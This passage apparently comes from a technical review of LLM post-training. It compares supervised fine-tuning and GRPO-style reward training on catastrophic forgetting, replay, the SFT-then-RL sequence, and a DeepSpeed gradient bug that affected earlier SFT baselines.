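- On the science questions, REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0, which ignores failing traces, behaved much like GRPO. An offline method that trained on both right and wrong answers from outside behaved like SFT.

Fresh samples therefore protect earlier skills even when the model learns only from successes. Chen, Razin and colleagues likewise reduced forgetting by refreshing the model's own traces.

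How far a model's outputs move during training may be a useful predictor of forgetting without being its cause. In later tests reported in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), the reward-trained model kept more of its earlier skill than the SFT model, even though its outputs had diverged further. SFT caused a larger change in which internal components the model relied on. Under SFT, earlier skills declined with every pass over the data, while under reward training they dropped and then recovered.

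*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) challenges the idea that fresh samples are necessary. Ordinary SFT learned the new task with far less forgetting when the researchers chose settings for retention as well as for gains on that task. They compared it with self-distillation, which uses fresh samples but is not reward training. Shenfeld and colleagues had searched widely over settings and still found a gap, so tuning may explain some of SFT's forgetting but probably not all of it.

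Reward training can also cause forgetting. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) tracked individual training problems and found that models lost the ability to solve some of them while learning to solve others. On mathematics, these losses grew until they offset much of the gain, and pass@32 declined.

A simple remedy for SFT is replay, which mixes examples of earlier tasks into the new data. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a model that mixes an old behaviour $p_o$ with a new one $p_n$:

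$$q_\beta = \beta\,p_o + (1-\beta)\,p_n.$$

SFT on the new data alone has its optimum at $\beta=0$, where the old behaviour has vanished. If a fraction $\lambda$ of the training data shows the old behaviour, the optimum is $\beta=\lambda$. In the same analysis, reward training with a drift penalty preserves the old behaviour, but its target already includes that behaviour. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) points out that such a comparison depends on the targets as well as the objectives.

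Replay data can come from the model itself. In *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had the latest version of the model answer a small number of old prompts, then added the high-scoring answers to the SFT data. They attribute the benefit to the answers matching the model's own distribution. But replaying the model's low-scoring answers did worse than ordinary replay, so selecting answers by score must matter too.

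### Supervised training first, then reward training

Most developers can run SFT on teacher traces and then reward training, so they don't have to choose between them. The SFT stage can teach the model to write answers that the verifier can parse. In the mock-politeness experiments, GRPO from the base model had no detectable effect on accuracy (−0.5 points). Kang and colleagues then ran SFT on traces that had the required layout but placeholders instead of reasoning. Accuracy rose from about 36% to 56%, and GRPO added another 3 points in both runs.

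The reverse test gave the model sound reasoning in a form that the reward program couldn't parse. Accuracy was below 4%, the program couldn't parse 95% of outputs, and in about half of the sample groups every sample received the same reward. GRPO therefore needed a parseable format, but the format alone doesn't explain the rise to 56%. SFT on traces in the right layout with shuffled content gained only 2.8 points, so most of the improvement probably came from the correct answers in the placeholder traces.

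SFT can also raise the pass rate enough for reward training to start. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) ran SFT on about 46,000 of DeepSeek-R1's traces, then 500 steps of GRPO. This sequence outperformed published methods that blend teacher traces into reward training from the start.

| Model | SFT alone | SFT, then GRPO | Best blended method |
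|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.2 | 57.0 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.9 | 43.7 | 21.5 |

The figures are averages over mathematics benchmarks for Qwen and over a smaller set of benchmarks for Llama. Llama had seen less mathematics in its original training, and its training reward started at about 60% after SFT, but started near zero and improved slowly with the blended methods. GRPO also helped outside mathematics. After SFT alone, Qwen scored 24.6% on GPQA, a set of four-option science questions, which is no better than guessing. GRPO raised that to 40.6%.

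Earlier papers had reported that the blended methods beat this sequence. Limozin and colleagues traced much of the difference to software errors in the SFT baselines. DeepSpeed, a widely used library, silently dropped all but the first part of each batch's gradient when it kept optimiser data in the computer's main memory. A smaller error gave tokens the wrong weights in the average loss. Fixing both raised the average SFT score from 48.3 to 54.0. The first error entered DeepSpeed in September 2024, so other studies from this period may also have underestimated SFT.

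The corrected SFT model also started reward training with a higher reward and finished with a higher score than the faulty one. A high SFT score can therefore be a good sign, at least when the alternative is a model that was undertrained on the same traces. It is less useful for predicting how much reward training will add. Sagtani and Garg's SFT model scored very high, and GRPO improved its score by a fraction of a point.

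GRPO learns only from groups of sampled answers that contain both passes and fails, and a model's average score doesn't show how common those groups are. Suppose one model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while another solves every problem half the time. Both have an average pass rate of 50%, but the first never produces a mixed group, while more than 99% of the second's groups of eight are mixed.

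Kang and colleagues sampled 16 answers per training question and counted the questions that the model got wrong under greedy decoding but right more often than chance when sampled. They corrected for chance because 16 random guesses at a four-option question include the right answer about 99% of the time. The number of these recoverable questions fell as GRPO's gains shrank. They then alternated GRPO with further SFT on the expert traces, giving the recoverable questions extra weight during SFT. Accuracy reached 74.5%, compared with about 70% for repeated GRPO. Once almost no recoverable questions remained, another pass of SFT lowered the score.
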